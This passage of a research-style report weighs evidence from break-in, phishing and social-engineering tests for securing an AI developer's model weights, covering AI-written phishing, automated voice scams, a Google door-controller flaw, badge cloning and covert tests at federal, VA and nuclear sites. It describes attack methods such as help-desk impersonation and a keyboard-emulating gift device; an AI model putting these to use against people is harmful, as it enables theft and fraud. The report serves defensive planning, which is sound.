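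Tomaschik built a working demonstration of the flaw but did not publish it. It unlocked doors without leaving an entry in the log, and the flaw also let an attacker keep out people with valid badges. He described the research at DEF CON in August 2018, and Sophos News covered it the next month in *Knock, knock* (2018). Gizmodo, citing Forbes, reported in *A Google Engineer Discovered a Vulnerability Letting Him Take Control of Keycard-Controlled Doors* that the demonstration took place at Google's campus in Sunnyvale, California.

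Tomaschik told Software House about the flaw on July 19, 2017. In late August, he learned that the existing hardware could not be repaired and that only new products would get the fix. He recommended that the company protect its messages with TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. Customers with the old devices could only replace them or keep attackers off the network that connected them.

A company's own staff can add to a break-in test, as this case shows. Tomaschik worked on Google's assessments team and had about two weeks with the equipment. Testers hired to get past a front desk would have had little reason to study messages between a door and its controller. If a real intruder had used the flaw, Google could have searched its door logs without finding any sign of the intrusion.

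Tomaschik did not show that a stranger could reach the network. He warned that there were probably more flaws, because he had worked without the manufacturer's internal information. The finding is nine years old and concerns office doors, so it is weak evidence of how Google protects its model weights today. Still, it is a rare published result from a test of an AI developer's physical security. It may have become public because the flaw was in another company's product, which gave Google a reason to warn other customers.

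### What a copied badge proves

A tester might copy an employee's badge in a café, where the law allows it, and use the copy that evening to enter an AI developer's office. This would show that a stranger can copy the badge, that the door's badge reader accepts the copy, and that the employee is allowed to open that door at that hour.

A copied badge might fail at a door that also requires a PIN. A guard might notice that the tester's face doesn't match the photograph on file, or someone watching the cameras might ask why an employee has come back at midnight. The copy opens only the doors the badge's owner can open, which may not include the server room. Using it at an empty side entrance doesn't test any of these defenses.

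A failed attempt to copy a badge is also limited evidence of security, since the next intruder might tailgate or bring better equipment. Even a scan of a genuine badge doesn't prove that its owner is present. A colleague scanned Google engineer Linwei Ding's badge while Ding was in China.

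## Controlled experiments on phishing, telephone pretexts and requests in person

An intruder who can't copy a badge can ask somebody for help instead. Researchers have measured how often people agree to such requests from strangers in person, by telephone or by email. They ran the experiments at universities, a hospital system and a large company, or with volunteers, but not at an AI developer. An AI developer's staff probably know more about computers than most of the participants did, but several results suggest that such knowledge gives limited protection.

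### Strangers who ask for keys or telephone

In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (Bullée and colleagues, 2015), 31 people visited the offices of 118 employees at the University of Twente in the Netherlands and, following a script, asked for their office keys. The researchers had randomly chosen half of the employees to receive advice about such tricks beforehand. Of the employees without the advice, 59 percent handed over their keys, compared with 37 percent of those with it, according to *Psychological manipulation*, Bullée's summary for CREST, a British center that studies security threats. With only about 59 people in each half, the exact size of that gap is uncertain.

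*Telephone-based social engineering attacks*, by Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, describes a similar experiment. Four callers told 48 employees that their computers were sending out spam, and that they could fix the problem by downloading and running a program from an unfamiliar website. About 46 percent of the employees who had received no warning did so. The CREST summary instead gives 40 percent for employees without a warning and 17 percent for those with one.

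According to CREST, the benefit disappeared when the researchers left more time between the advice and the attack. A company that tests its staff a week after a security briefing therefore sees them at their best, whereas a real attacker can wait until the briefing's effect has faded.

A university office is easier to reach than an AI developer's, where a stranger would first have to pass a guard or a locked door, so the experiment on handing over keys is more relevant to what happens after an intruder has tailgated in. It also measures how often people comply, which a break-in test can't do. A tester who gets a key from the first person they ask doesn't know whether that person was unusually trusting or whether most of the floor would have done the same.

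### Phishing training at a hospital system and a large company

Many companies send their staff simulated phishing messages and show a training page to anyone who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, examined whether these pages help, using data on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital system randomly divided the employees into five groups and sent each employee one simulated message a month for eight months in 2023. Four groups saw different kinds of training page after a click, and a control group saw only an error message.

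The training made little difference. On average, the trained groups' click rate was 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Employees who had just completed the annual security course did no better than those who had completed it many months earlier.

One likely reason is that people ignored the training pages. More than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed only 24 percent. Those who completed an interactive lesson were 19 percent less likely to click on a later message than those who opened one without finishing. People who finished a page without interactive questions showed no such improvement, so Ho and colleagues think the interactive lesson itself may have helped, although those who completed it may also have been more careful to begin with.

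Over the eight months, 56 percent of employees clicked at least once. Hundreds avoided the first seven messages and clicked on the eighth.

An earlier experiment found that training did slight harm. For *Phishing in Organizations*, Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021) worked with a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Over 15 months, the company sent eight simulated phishing messages to each of 14,733 employees and offered a random half of them a voluntary training page after a mistake. The half offered training clicked 3,593 times, compared with 3,087 times for the other half, a difference of less than one percentage point per message. They also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password, more often (2,730 times against 2,155). The researchers suggest that the page may have given employees a false sense that the IT department was protecting them.

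Warnings on the messages themselves worked much better. Employees who saw a short notice that an email looked suspicious clicked 1,427 times, while a similar number of employees without the notice clicked 3,964 times. A longer notice that listed the reasons for suspicion was not significantly better than the short one.

In a follow-up, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain and Jost concluded that training works mainly as a periodic reminder, since few employees read the content. They describe phishing as a problem of attention rather than knowledge, even for the employees who fall for it most. An AI researcher who could explain phishing might still click on a phishing message between meetings. The company experiment fits this view, since office staff who used computers all day did not click significantly less than team leaders in the field who rarely used them.

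### Why click rates depend on the message

Across the ten messages at UC San Diego Health, the share of recipients who clicked ranged from 1.8 to 30.8 percent. The general topic doesn't explain this range. Two messages concerned staff benefits, but the click rate was 7.6 percent for the one about open enrollment and 30.8 percent for the one about vacation policy.

The table compares the control group with the average of the four trained groups for seven of the messages.

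| Subject of the message | Clicked, no training | Clicked, trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Account login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Open enrollment | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

If the hospital system had sent everyone the Outlook message before training and the vacation message afterward, the click rate would have risen about seventeenfold, and the training would have looked disastrous. Reversing the messages would have produced a 94 percent drop, which a training company could have advertised as a success. Both changes would have been due mostly to the difference between the messages rather than to the employees.

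A fair test of phishing training compares responses to messages of equal difficulty. Ho and colleagues controlled for difficulty by sending each message to trained and untrained employees in the same month, and by giving different groups the messages in different orders. In *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) used the NIST Phish Scale to grade the difficulty of messages in a study of about 4,000 people at a financial technology company. The scale rates a message by how many warning signs it contains and how well its story fits the recipient's work.

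If one AI developer reported a click rate of 2 percent and another reported 10 percent, outsiders couldn't tell which had the more careful staff, because the second company might have hired better testers.

Test messages also usually skip the spam filter. UC San Diego Health set its filter to let them through, so its click rates apply only to real phishing messages that reach an inbox.

### Phishing written by AI

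AI models can now research a person online and write them a convincing message, but trials give conflicting results on whether the models do this as well as a human expert.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, sent messages to 101 volunteers in four groups. Ordinary scam emails got clicks from 12 percent of recipients, compared with 54 percent for messages by human experts, 54 percent for messages by AI alone, and 56 percent for AI messages with some human help. Each group had only about 25 people, so one more click would change a group's rate by about four percentage points.

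The volunteers had signed up through university flyers and mailing lists for a study of "targeted marketing emails", and had stated where they worked or studied and in what field. Because they had some reason to expect interesting messages from strangers, the 54 percent figure is not a reliable forecast for a company's own staff.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger trial with 7,741 employees of a German university, TU Braunschweig. Their software searched the web for each person's email address, summarized the results as a profile, and wrote a message based on it. The results were as follows:

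| Kind of message | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Personalized by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalized by a person | 99 | 24.2% |

The 10.0 percent is a share of the messages sent. The other three figures are shares of the messages delivered, and on that basis the 10.0 percent would be 10.4 percent.

Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalization by AI almost triples the click rate, but this probably overstates the effect. Everyone who received a personalized message had public information online, while most people who received a generic one did not. Among people with public information, the generic messages had click rates of 3.3 to 7.6 percent, depending on the message and on how much was known about the recipient. The topics also differed, as the generic messages concerned a password and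 a staff survey, while the personalized ones were mostly about academic matters such as conferences and collaborations.

A real attack could also do better, for several reasons. The university had warned employees that a phishing exercise was coming. The researchers used only freely available models running on their own computers, and their software read only the first five search results for each address. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, commercial models from 2024 that could browse the web more freely. Neither trial used the best models of 2026.

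People with the longest profiles were the least likely to click on AI-personalized messages, at 6.3 percent, compared with more than 12 percent in the other two groups. The software reused less of the available detail when profiles were longer, and people with a large public presence may also be more wary. Researchers at AI developers often have long public profiles, but relying on this protection would be unwise because a better model could make better use of the material.

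The personalized AI messages cost about three cents each, while the human writer spent seven minutes on each target. That difference matters to an attacker who wants to reach thousands of people. If only 20 people at an AI developer can copy the weights, an attacker could write to all of them by hand in two hours and 20 minutes. AI makes it cheaper to target the other employees, whose accounts might provide a way in.

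Other studies support this less directly. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a test in which about 9,000 staff at another large university received messages designed to look internal. The AI-written messages could match those written by people. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports that people found AI-written messages less suspicious the more personal they were, but people may act differently at work than their survey answers suggest.

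AI can also help defenders detect phishing. When Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 381 emails, it detected 97.25 percent of the phishing messages and flagged no legitimate ones. But attackers can adapt to a filter, and a message that gets past it might be the one sent to the person they most need to deceive.

### Telephone calls made by AI

In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) built a system that automated voice phishing calls, each of which had previously required a human caller. The system transcribed the other person's speech, used a language model to write a reply, and read the reply aloud in a synthetic voice.

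"On the Feasibility of Fully AI-Automated Vishing Attacks" reports a test of ViKing, an AI system that phones people and tries to get sensitive information from them. The 240 volunteers played employees of a fictitious company and held information they were supposed to protect. Of these, 52 percent disclosed sensitive information. The share was 77 percent among those who received no warning and 33 percent among those who received the strongest one. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16.

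The volunteers were protecting invented data for an invented employer, so they had little to lose, and Figueiredo and colleagues caution that their rates don't carry over directly to real life. The effect of the warnings is more informative, and it resembles the result of the Twente telephone experiment with real employees, in which advice also cut compliance by more than half.

Staff can't rely on their hearing to tell whether a caller's voice is synthetic. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 16 short scam recordings to 22 people. Half the recordings used human voices and half used synthetic ones. The listeners identified the voices correctly 37.5 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing, and they were often fairly confident when they were wrong. The sample was very small.

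A survey of 4,100 American adults, summarized in *AI voice phishing performs on par with human scammers*, found that frequent users of AI were no better at recognizing synthetic voices than people who had never used it. Across five kinds of scam, 16.5 percent said they would or might comply. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller sounded, whether or not the listener thought the caller was an AI.

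An AI developer therefore gains little by teaching employees to listen for odd pauses. Having them hang up and call back on a number from the company directory is safer, and it works equally well against human callers.

### One click among many employees

Suppose each person in a company has a 1 percent chance of acting on a phishing message. That is below the median rates in phishing simulations, which are about 1.4 percent by email and 2 percent by telephone, according to figures from Verizon's annual report on data breaches cited by Keepnet, which sells such simulations.

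The chance that one person doesn't act is 0.99, so if people act independently, the chance that at least one of 1,000 employees acts is 1 - 0.99^1000, or more than 99.9 percent. If only 20 people have access to the model weights and the attacker writes to just those 20, the chance is 1 - 0.99^20, or about 18 percent.

| Chance that each person acts | At least one of 20 | At least one of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
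| 0.1% | 2% | 63% |
| 1% | 18% | more than 99.9% |
| 10% | 88% | more than 99.9% |

Training lowers these numbers only slightly. In the San Diego experiment, trained employees were about 9.5 percent less likely to click. Applied to the 1 percent assumption, that would reduce the chance that at least one of the 20 people acts from 18.2 to 16.6 percent. Cutting the number of people with access from 20 to 10 instead would reduce it to 9.6 percent. If the attacker sent all 20 people one message a month for a year, the chance that at least one of them would act would be 91 percent.

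The 18 percent figure is correct only if each person's decision is unrelated to anyone else's. In practice, colleagues warn each other, and a security team can delete a message from every inbox after the first report. A message about a real office event might also fool many people or nobody. If all 20 people always reacted the same way, the chance that at least one acted would be 1 percent. The chance could also be slightly higher than 18 percent. If one careless person had a 20 percent chance of acting and the other 19 had none, the average would still be 1 percent, but the chance that at least one acted would be 20 percent.

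In the San Diego data, each employee received seven or eight phishing messages, and the average message got clicks from nearly 13 percent of its recipients. If every decision had been independent, about 64 percent of employees would have clicked at least once. The actual figure was 56 percent, because some people clicked repeatedly.

Somebody in a large company will almost certainly make a mistake, so the company needs to know how soon it would find out. In the company experiment by Lain and colleagues, employees used a button to report about 9 percent of the simulated phishing messages, and their reports could reveal a new campaign within minutes of its start. If each of 20 recipients independently had a 9 percent chance of reporting a message, the chance of at least one report would be about 85 percent, compared with 9 percent if the attacker wrote to only one of them. Reporting is therefore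 a better defense against a broad campaign than against a message to one carefully chosen person.

The more useful measure is what an attacker can open with an employee's stolen login. Access to an ordinary mailbox gives the attacker a starting point for further deception, but if the login lets them copy model weights without anyone else's approval, one mistake may be enough for them to steal the weights. At SL3, RAND recommends an exercise in which testers start with an employee's login, which measures this access without deceiving anyone.

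### Google's objection to phishing tests

Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) argues that companies should stop trying to trick their employees. Google ran annual phishing tests because FedRAMP, the US government's approval program for cloud services, required them. The paper compares these tests to surprise fire evacuations in the late 19th and early 20th centuries, which were more likely to injure people than to prepare them. Survival improved when buildings got wider doors, better exits and, later, sprinklers.

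Google has several objections:

- There is no evidence that the tests lead to fewer successful attacks.
- Some tests require the company to switch off its own defenses, which exaggerates the risk. Someone may then forget to switch them back on.
- The security team has to deal with thousands of needless reports.
- Employees feel that the security team has tricked them, and may trust it less in a real emergency.

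Google proposes replacing unannounced phishing tests with announced drills. Employees receive an email labeled as a phishing exercise, with an explanation of what to look for and a request to report it. The company records how many employees report it and how long the first report takes.

Google cites a study of 14,000 people, apparently the one by Lain and colleagues, as evidence that phishing tests are counterproductive. But the company in that study sent simulated phishing messages to all participants. The study compared people who were offered training after a mistake with people who weren't, so it can't show whether sending the messages was better or worse than sending none. The San Diego experiment has the same limitation. Google also helped fund that experiment with a gift, according to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity training programs don't prevent employees from falling for phishing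 scams*, though the random assignment of employees makes it harder for a funder's views to affect the result.

The best argument for keeping unannounced tests is that an announced drill can't show whether people notice a deceptive message they aren't expecting. Most of what researchers know about reporting speed also comes from unannounced messages. Lain and Jost found that reminders help, which is another reason to continue, although a company could remind its staff without tricking them.

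Deciding how far a test should go is harder. Sophos' *Phake phishing* warns companies against using pretexts about job security or personal details from social media, and against punishing people who click. Sophos is a security vendor, so it has an interest in the subject, but its advice would reduce the harm to trust that Google describes. The advice would also rule out the kind of personalized messages that worked best at TU Braunschweig. Companies might reasonably compromise by sending such messages only to people who have agreed to occasional realistic tests, such as the few with access to the weights.

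Since 2024, researchers have moved closer to Google's view that companies should rely on technical defenses, but most still see a role for training. In their 2025 security conference talk, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, Dameff and Mirian of the San Diego team said that training as companies now run it doesn't work and that companies should find better uses for the time. IEEE's publication Transmitter (2025) recommended combining modern training with technology. In August 2026, BIFOLD, the Berlin institute where part of the TU Braunschweig team works, called for awareness training that includes personalized attacks, and for defenses that assume some accounts will be compromised anyway.

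Organizations have remained under outside pressure to run the tests. In 2025, Ho and colleagues listed regulations and insurance guidelines among the reasons organizations train their staff, and reported that the US health department recommends that medium and large healthcare organizations run monthly phishing simulations.

### What hardware security keys stop

Google says it "hasn't had to seriously worry about password phishing in nearly a decade" and credits technical defenses, including logins that can't be phished. Hardware security keys provide such logins.

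When an employee registers a security key with a website, the key creates two linked numbers. It keeps the private one and gives the public one to the site. At each login, the site sends a new random number, and the browser adds the address of the site it is actually connected to. When the employee touches the key, it signs both with the private number, and the site checks the signature with the public number.

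Even a perfect copy of a login page has a different address from the real one, so the security key either has no login for that address or produces a response that the real site rejects. If an employee doesn't notice the difference and types in their password, the thief still can't log in without the key. The best access cards use a similar challenge and response, but the key's signed response also includes the site's address, which stops an attacker from relaying messages between the employee and the real site. Passkeys, which Google recommends, work the same way but can be stored on a phone or computer.

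Other second login steps are weaker than hardware keys. An employee can read a six-digit code to a caller or type it into a fake page, and the attacker can use it within seconds. A caller posing as the IT department may also persuade an employee to approve a login request on their phone, as Brilliance Security Magazine's *When the Voice Sounds Real* explains. A company that issues hardware keys but accepts codes as a backup remains vulnerable to code theft.

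The keys would not have protected the Twente employees who installed a program during a phone call, since a malicious program can act after the employee has logged in. It can also steal the small file that keeps a browser logged in, which an attacker may be able to use elsewhere until it expires. Allowing only approved software, as Anthropic says it does, is a better defense against such programs, and short login periods limit the damage.

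A caller can pretend to be an employee who has lost their security key and ask the help desk to register a new one. The help desk needs a reliable way to verify the caller's identity, such as a video call with the employee's manager or a visit in person. Login systems also can't stop a researcher from holding a door open for a friendly stranger or describing an unpublished training method to them.

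If a company requires hardware keys everywhere, counting the passwords employees enter on a fake login page mostly measures an attack that would fail. Testers would learn more by calling the help desk to ask for a replacement key.

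## Covert break-in tests of guarded buildings and data centers

Most published results from guarded sites are based on a few dozen attempts, because testers have to enter buildings one at a time, while a phishing trial can reach thousands of employees in a month. Auditors, researchers and regulators have released results for US federal buildings, a Dutch university and US nuclear plants, none of which is an AI developer or a data center. Google, which does develop AI, has published an exercise in which its testers sent gadgets into the company instead of people.

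### Weapons in visitors' bags

In 2024, investigators from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tried to carry weapons past the guards at 14 federal buildings. In each of 27 tests, they brought a bag containing a baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife. The guards missed the item in 13 tests (48 percent), according to GAO's *Federal Protective Service* (2025).

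The buildings contained offices that the public visits, such as Social Security offices. The guards worked for several private companies, which the Federal Protective Service (FPS) oversees. Eleven of the 14 buildings were in the two highest of the government's five risk levels. GAO chose the buildings for variety, not at random, so the failure rate may not apply to federal buildings in general.

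Members of the public could enter the buildings once guards had screened them, so the investigators weren't breaking in. The closest equivalent at an AI developer is searching people for phones, laptops and memory sticks, which RAND recommends banning near protected machines at SL4. Guards might do worse at this because a memory stick is smaller than a baton and doesn't look dangerous, or better because they would have fewer people to search.

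FPS runs its own covert tests, and guards failed about half of those too. Its records listed 529 tests for fiscal years 2020 to 2023, but the auditors discarded 41, some because the written description contradicted the recorded result or didn't describe a test at all. With 488 tests left, the margin of error from chance is about four percentage points either way. That margin doesn't account for inconsistent record-keeping, and FPS staff had logged similar outcomes as a pass in one place and a fail in another.

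Over the same four years, the guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many items they missed, and a visitor who forgot she was carrying pepper spray is easier to catch than someone hiding it. An AI developer that counts the strangers its front desk turns away would have the same difficulty interpreting its count.

### What the agency learned from its failures

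FPS gave "human factor" as the reason for failure in more than 80 percent of cases, but the written descriptions often pointed to a more specific cause, such as faulty equipment or a guard who skipped the second search. Retraining was also haphazard. Some guards who had missed a mock bomb took a course on detecting explosives, while others took one on searching sensitive areas of the body.

FPS also couldn't use its computer system for tracking guards to find out who had been on duty during the auditors' tests, or whether those guards were qualified.

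GAO made four recommendations, three of them about recording and learning from covert tests. All four were still open as of the latest update in May 2026. FPS had promised in a memo to document, analyze and track its test data, but without saying who would analyze the data or how. An AI developer could also learn little from its tests if it recorded only that a tester "got past the guard" and not whether the guard skipped a check, followed a bad instruction or had no way to verify the tester's story.

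### Hospital rooms closed to the public

In 2025, the auditors tested 30 medical facilities run by the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA). An investigator carried a knife in a backpack into each one, and nobody detected it. Twenty-eight of the facilities had no metal detectors, and at another the detector was not in use. At the remaining facility, the alarm went off but nobody questioned the investigator. Only this last failure needed a covert test to reveal it, because an escorted walk through the other 29 facilities would have shown that their detectors were missing or unused.

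The investigators also looked for ways into nonpublic areas at 16 of the facilities, which is closer to a break-in. GAO reports that they succeeded at eight, reaching staff offices, storage areas, treatment rooms and a laboratory for drawing blood. Locked doors stopped them at five facilities. Staff questioned them at two, after they had entered.

In a third test, an investigator sat in a waiting room for five minutes and drank from what looked like a bottle of vodka. Staff confronted the investigator in one of 26 attempts, although guards or police were nearby in eight of them. An AI developer might reasonably worry that staff on a research floor would be just as passive if a stranger sat at someone else's desk.

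Managers at two VA medical centers worried that metal detectors would slow visitors down or make the building less welcoming. Government Executive's *VA security personnel aren’t detecting knives or booze* (2026) reports that 58 percent of VA medical facilities said they were short of police officers and the department was trying to raise officers' pay.

### Staged laptop thefts at Twente

In a test at the University of Twente, doctoral researcher Trajce Dimkov lent laptops to 30 randomly chosen staff members and told them they were taking part in a user survey. He then asked students to steal the laptops. *Stealing for science* (2012) reports that 30 of their 60 attempts succeeded.

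Shaw writes in *How secure is your security?* that Dimkov had asked the staff to chain the laptop to the desk, lock the door whenever they left and set a password. Some forgot to lock the door. In other cases, the students got the laptop by inventing a cover story.

*Laptop theft* (Dimkov, Pieters and Hartel, 2010), an earlier study from the same project, compared records of real laptop thefts at two universities with the results of penetration tests. It concluded that cameras and access controls played only a limited role, and that the staff's security awareness mattered most. Cameras are hard to use well at universities, because hundreds of outsiders walk around every day and a stranger on the screen isn't suspicious. A camera could help more on a floor where everyone is supposed to have a badge, if somebody is watching the screen.

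Awareness training might not have prevented the thefts, since the effect of advice given to staff in Twente's other experiments faded over time. A self-locking door would have protected a forgetful employee's laptop without any training.

The students had to reach a particular object and leave with it, so their success rate covers more of the steps in a theft than the GAO tests do. It does not measure access to the data, because a thief would also have to get past the password and any encryption.

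### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

US nuclear plants undergo much more elaborate tests called force-on-force exercises. A mock attack force tries to reach and simulate destroying enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel, while guards try to stop it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspects each plant this way every three years. It also tests two facilities that process nuclear material such as highly enriched uranium, where the attackers may try to steal the material instead. Theft is the better comparison for model weights, because a thief also has to get out, which gives the guards a second chance to stop them.

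The attackers have to match the "design basis threat", an official description of the people, equipment and tactics that a plant must be able to defend against. It serves a similar purpose to RAND's classes of attacker. The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes how the exercises worked in 2025:

1. Inspectors walk around the site, learn how many guards defend it and from where, and run tabletop drills on a model of the plant.
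2. They use what they have learned to write attack scenarios aimed at the plant's likely weaknesses. Active-duty members of US Special Operations Command advise them.
3. The mock force carries out the attacks on the real site, with electronic equipment simulating the weapons and explosives.
4. The inspectors grade each exercise, and the plant corrects any serious weakness they find.

The NRC tells nuclear plants about force-on-force exercises in advance, so the exercises are not covert. It does keep the schedule from the public, as its *Frequently Asked Questions About Force-on-Force Security Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants* explains. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections* gives safety and logistics as the reasons for the advance notice. The plant has to provide two sets of guards, one to take part in the exercise and another to keep protecting the reactor. Without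 that notice, guards in a covert test may treat the tester as a real intruder, as sheriff's deputies in Iowa did in 2019 when they arrested two testers at a courthouse.

Inspectors give an exercise one of four grades. It is effective if the guards carried out their approved defense properly, and ineffective if they did not. It is marginal if the guards saved part of a set of vital equipment but the attackers reached the rest first. It is indeterminate if a problem with the exercise itself prevented the inspectors from judging the outcome.

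In 2025, 30 of 33 exercises were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Bad weather prevented two more, and a lapse in government funding prevented another. Each year from 2018 to 2025 had between zero and two ineffective exercises. The regulator classed all the resulting findings as "very low" significance, which seems to understate the seriousness of a failed defense.

The 6 percent failure rate at nuclear plants isn't directly comparable to the 48 percent at federal buildings, because the nuclear guards knew a test was coming and had time to prepare. But Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed to prevent a simulated meltdown, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman works at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, and is a longtime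 critic of the regulator. He accepts that plants have improved significantly since then.

Lyman writes that the NRC supplied the mock attackers in the early tests, but the agency says that plant operators did, often using guards from their own sites, and that this made the tests inconsistent. Since the reforms that followed September 11, 2001, the mock attackers have trained to a common standard, and their role has been separate from that of the plant's guards.

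### Letting the plants run the exercises

In April 2026, the commission approved a different system (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). During the current three-year cycle, plants will have more say in writing the scenarios, and exercise results will be used mainly for learning and correcting weaknesses. After the cycle ends in 2028, each plant will conduct its own exercise while the regulator observes.

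The NRC argues that the revised inspection program as a whole keeps its goals while using about half the resources. Its *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* (2026) adds that the NRC will still review and approve the scenarios that plants help to write. Lyman objects that self-run exercises give plants too many chances to make the defenders win. He also doubts that the change is legal, because Congress wrote NRC-run inspections into law in 2005.

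An AI developer that hires its own testers can also choose an easy scenario, perhaps without meaning to. A security manager who has just installed turnstiles will want to test them, while an outsider might start with the loading dock.

The nuclear program also offers a way to publish results without helping intruders. Its annual public report gives the number of exercises and how many received each grade, and a confidential version contains the details. An AI developer with several offices and data centers could do the same without naming a site. For a company with only two buildings, the numbers might reveal too much about each one.

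### How much a few dozen attempts can show

GAO's tests produced 13 failures in 27 attempts. If every test had the same chance of failure and the tests didn't affect one another, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 29 to 68 percent (an exact 95 percent confidence interval). There would be about a 2.5 percent chance of 13 or more failures if the true rate were 29 percent, and the same chance of 13 or fewer if it were 68 percent.

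| Site and attempt | Times the defense failed | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal buildings: weapon in a bag | 13 of 27 | 48% | 29–68% |
| VA facilities: entry to nonpublic areas | 8 of 16 | 50% | 25–75% |
| University of Twente: laptop theft | 30 of 60 | 50% | 37–63% |
| Nuclear sites, 2025: ineffective exercises | 2 of 33 | 6% | 1–20% |

The real uncertainty is larger. The 27 federal tests took place in only 14 buildings, so many of them probably involved the same equipment and instructions, and perhaps the same guard. If tests in the same building always had the same result, there would be only 14 independent observations. If half of those were failures, the interval would widen to 23–77 percent. The intervals also don't account for how GAO chose its buildings.

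The similar shares in the first three rows are a coincidence. The attempts differed too much for an AI developer to treat 50 percent as a general failure rate for guarded buildings.

A single company will usually have far fewer results. Suppose an AI developer tests its data center once a year, and all five attempts in five years fail. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success, the chance that all five fail is (1 − *p*)^5. When *p* is 45 percent, this is 0.55^5, or about 5 percent. So by the usual 95 percent standard, five failures are just compatible with a building that nearly half of such intruders could enter. The two-sided method in the table above would put the upper limit at 52 percent.

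| Attempts, all of which failed | Highest chance of success still compatible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

A building that lets in one intruder in ten would withstand all five tests 59 percent of the time. To show with the same confidence that an intruder's chance of getting in is no more than 5 percent, the company would need 59 failed attempts in a row. Those attempts would cost $236,000 at $4,000 each, the lowest price ISACA gives for a penetration test, and the guards would probably recognize the testers long before the end.

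The calculation also assumes that the company repeats the same test. In practice, testers might pose as delivery workers one year and use a cloned badge the next, and the company fixes what they find in between. Trying five different methods once each provides very little evidence about any one of them.

One successful entry proves that a way in exists, so full break-in tests are better for finding weaknesses than for estimating how often intruders would succeed. A company that wants a rate could run a smaller, cheaper test. It could ask 60 employees from another office to follow colleagues through controlled doors without showing a badge, and count how many people challenge them. That would be as many attempts as Dimkov's students made.

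### Google's plasma globes

In 2012, two Google security engineers bought five USB-powered plasma globes, decorative lamps that produce small colored sparks, to use as gifts, and hid a chip in the cable. The chip made the computer treat the lamp as a keyboard. Some minutes after an employee plugged in the lamp, the chip typed commands that gave the testers access. One of the engineers, who writes as lcamtuf, describes the project in *The Google plasma globe affair of 2012*.

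Posing as a keyboard worked well because computers accept keyboards without installing anything, and company security software rarely monitored them at the time. Hi-Network's *Google's hackers*, which summarizes Google's documentary about the exercise, says that the testers sent the globes to employees who were celebrating a work anniversary. They were testing the security around plans for Google Glass, the company's computerized eyeglasses. lcamtuf says that the documentary gets some small details wrong but confirms that the trick worked.

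This is a single success that the people who ran the exercise chose to describe. The account omits how many employees plugged in a globe, how long it took anyone to notice and how close the testers came to the plans. A company is also more likely to make a film about an old, clever attack than a recent, dull one. The exercise still shows that a plausible present could get a hostile device onto a desk at a technology company with a strong security team, without a tester having to pass a guard.

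At SL3, RAND advises that computers refuse unapproved devices. This would help against such a gift, unless the device can pass itself off as an approved one. Google has since published a tool that defends against this kind of typing attack. A mailroom search would be less reliable, because the globe was a working lamp.

The globes came from Google's red team, which began in 2010 as a side project for interested employees. Google says that the team imitates attackers ranging from lone criminals to governments and malicious insiders, and that it will give up some realism for safety. In exercises that focus on detection, the defenders can look up what the testers have done so they can quickly rule out a real intruder. In others, Google tests the whole process of finding the attackers and removing them from its systems. The second kind is the more useful model for a physical test, because guards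 and security staff have to notice a stranger and then work out what the stranger touched.

### What carries over to an AI data center

The federal buildings, hospitals and university offices all admitted many outsiders. An AI data center normally doesn't, so guards can check each visitor against a list, and a stranger in a corridor should stand out. Testers would therefore probably succeed less often at a finished data center than they did at entering hospital rooms or stealing laptops. The hospital and laptop results are more relevant to an AI developer's office, where job candidates, guests and caterers come and go.

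Intruders are harder to spot while a data center is being built or expanded. Electricians, plumbers and equipment suppliers from many firms may need access on the same day, so guards can't know every face, and a person with a hard hat and a toolbox looks ordinary. A test after the building is finished doesn't show whether an intruder could have entered during construction and left something behind. As Anthropic begins to build its own data centers, it would learn more by testing a site during construction and again after it opens.

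GAO's findings about guards apply fairly well to data centers, at least those that also use contract guards. The company paying for protection may not know who is on duty or how they were trained, and it may not have enough guards. Social Security offices closed for several hours or a full day 510 times over three fiscal years because FPS couldn't provide guards. A data center can't just close when a guard is missing, so it would have to run with an empty post. A test on a fully staffed weekday morning wouldn't show how secure the site is during an understaffed night shift.

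The VA and Twente tests differ most from an attack on an AI data center in how much an intruder must do after getting in to obtain usable data. A VA investigator succeeded by opening the right door, and a Twente student by carrying a laptop out of an office. Someone who reaches the machines in an AI data center still has to get readable weights out of them. The nuclear exercises involve a similar problem, so success in them depends on whether the attackers reach the equipment that matters, not on whether they get through the fence.

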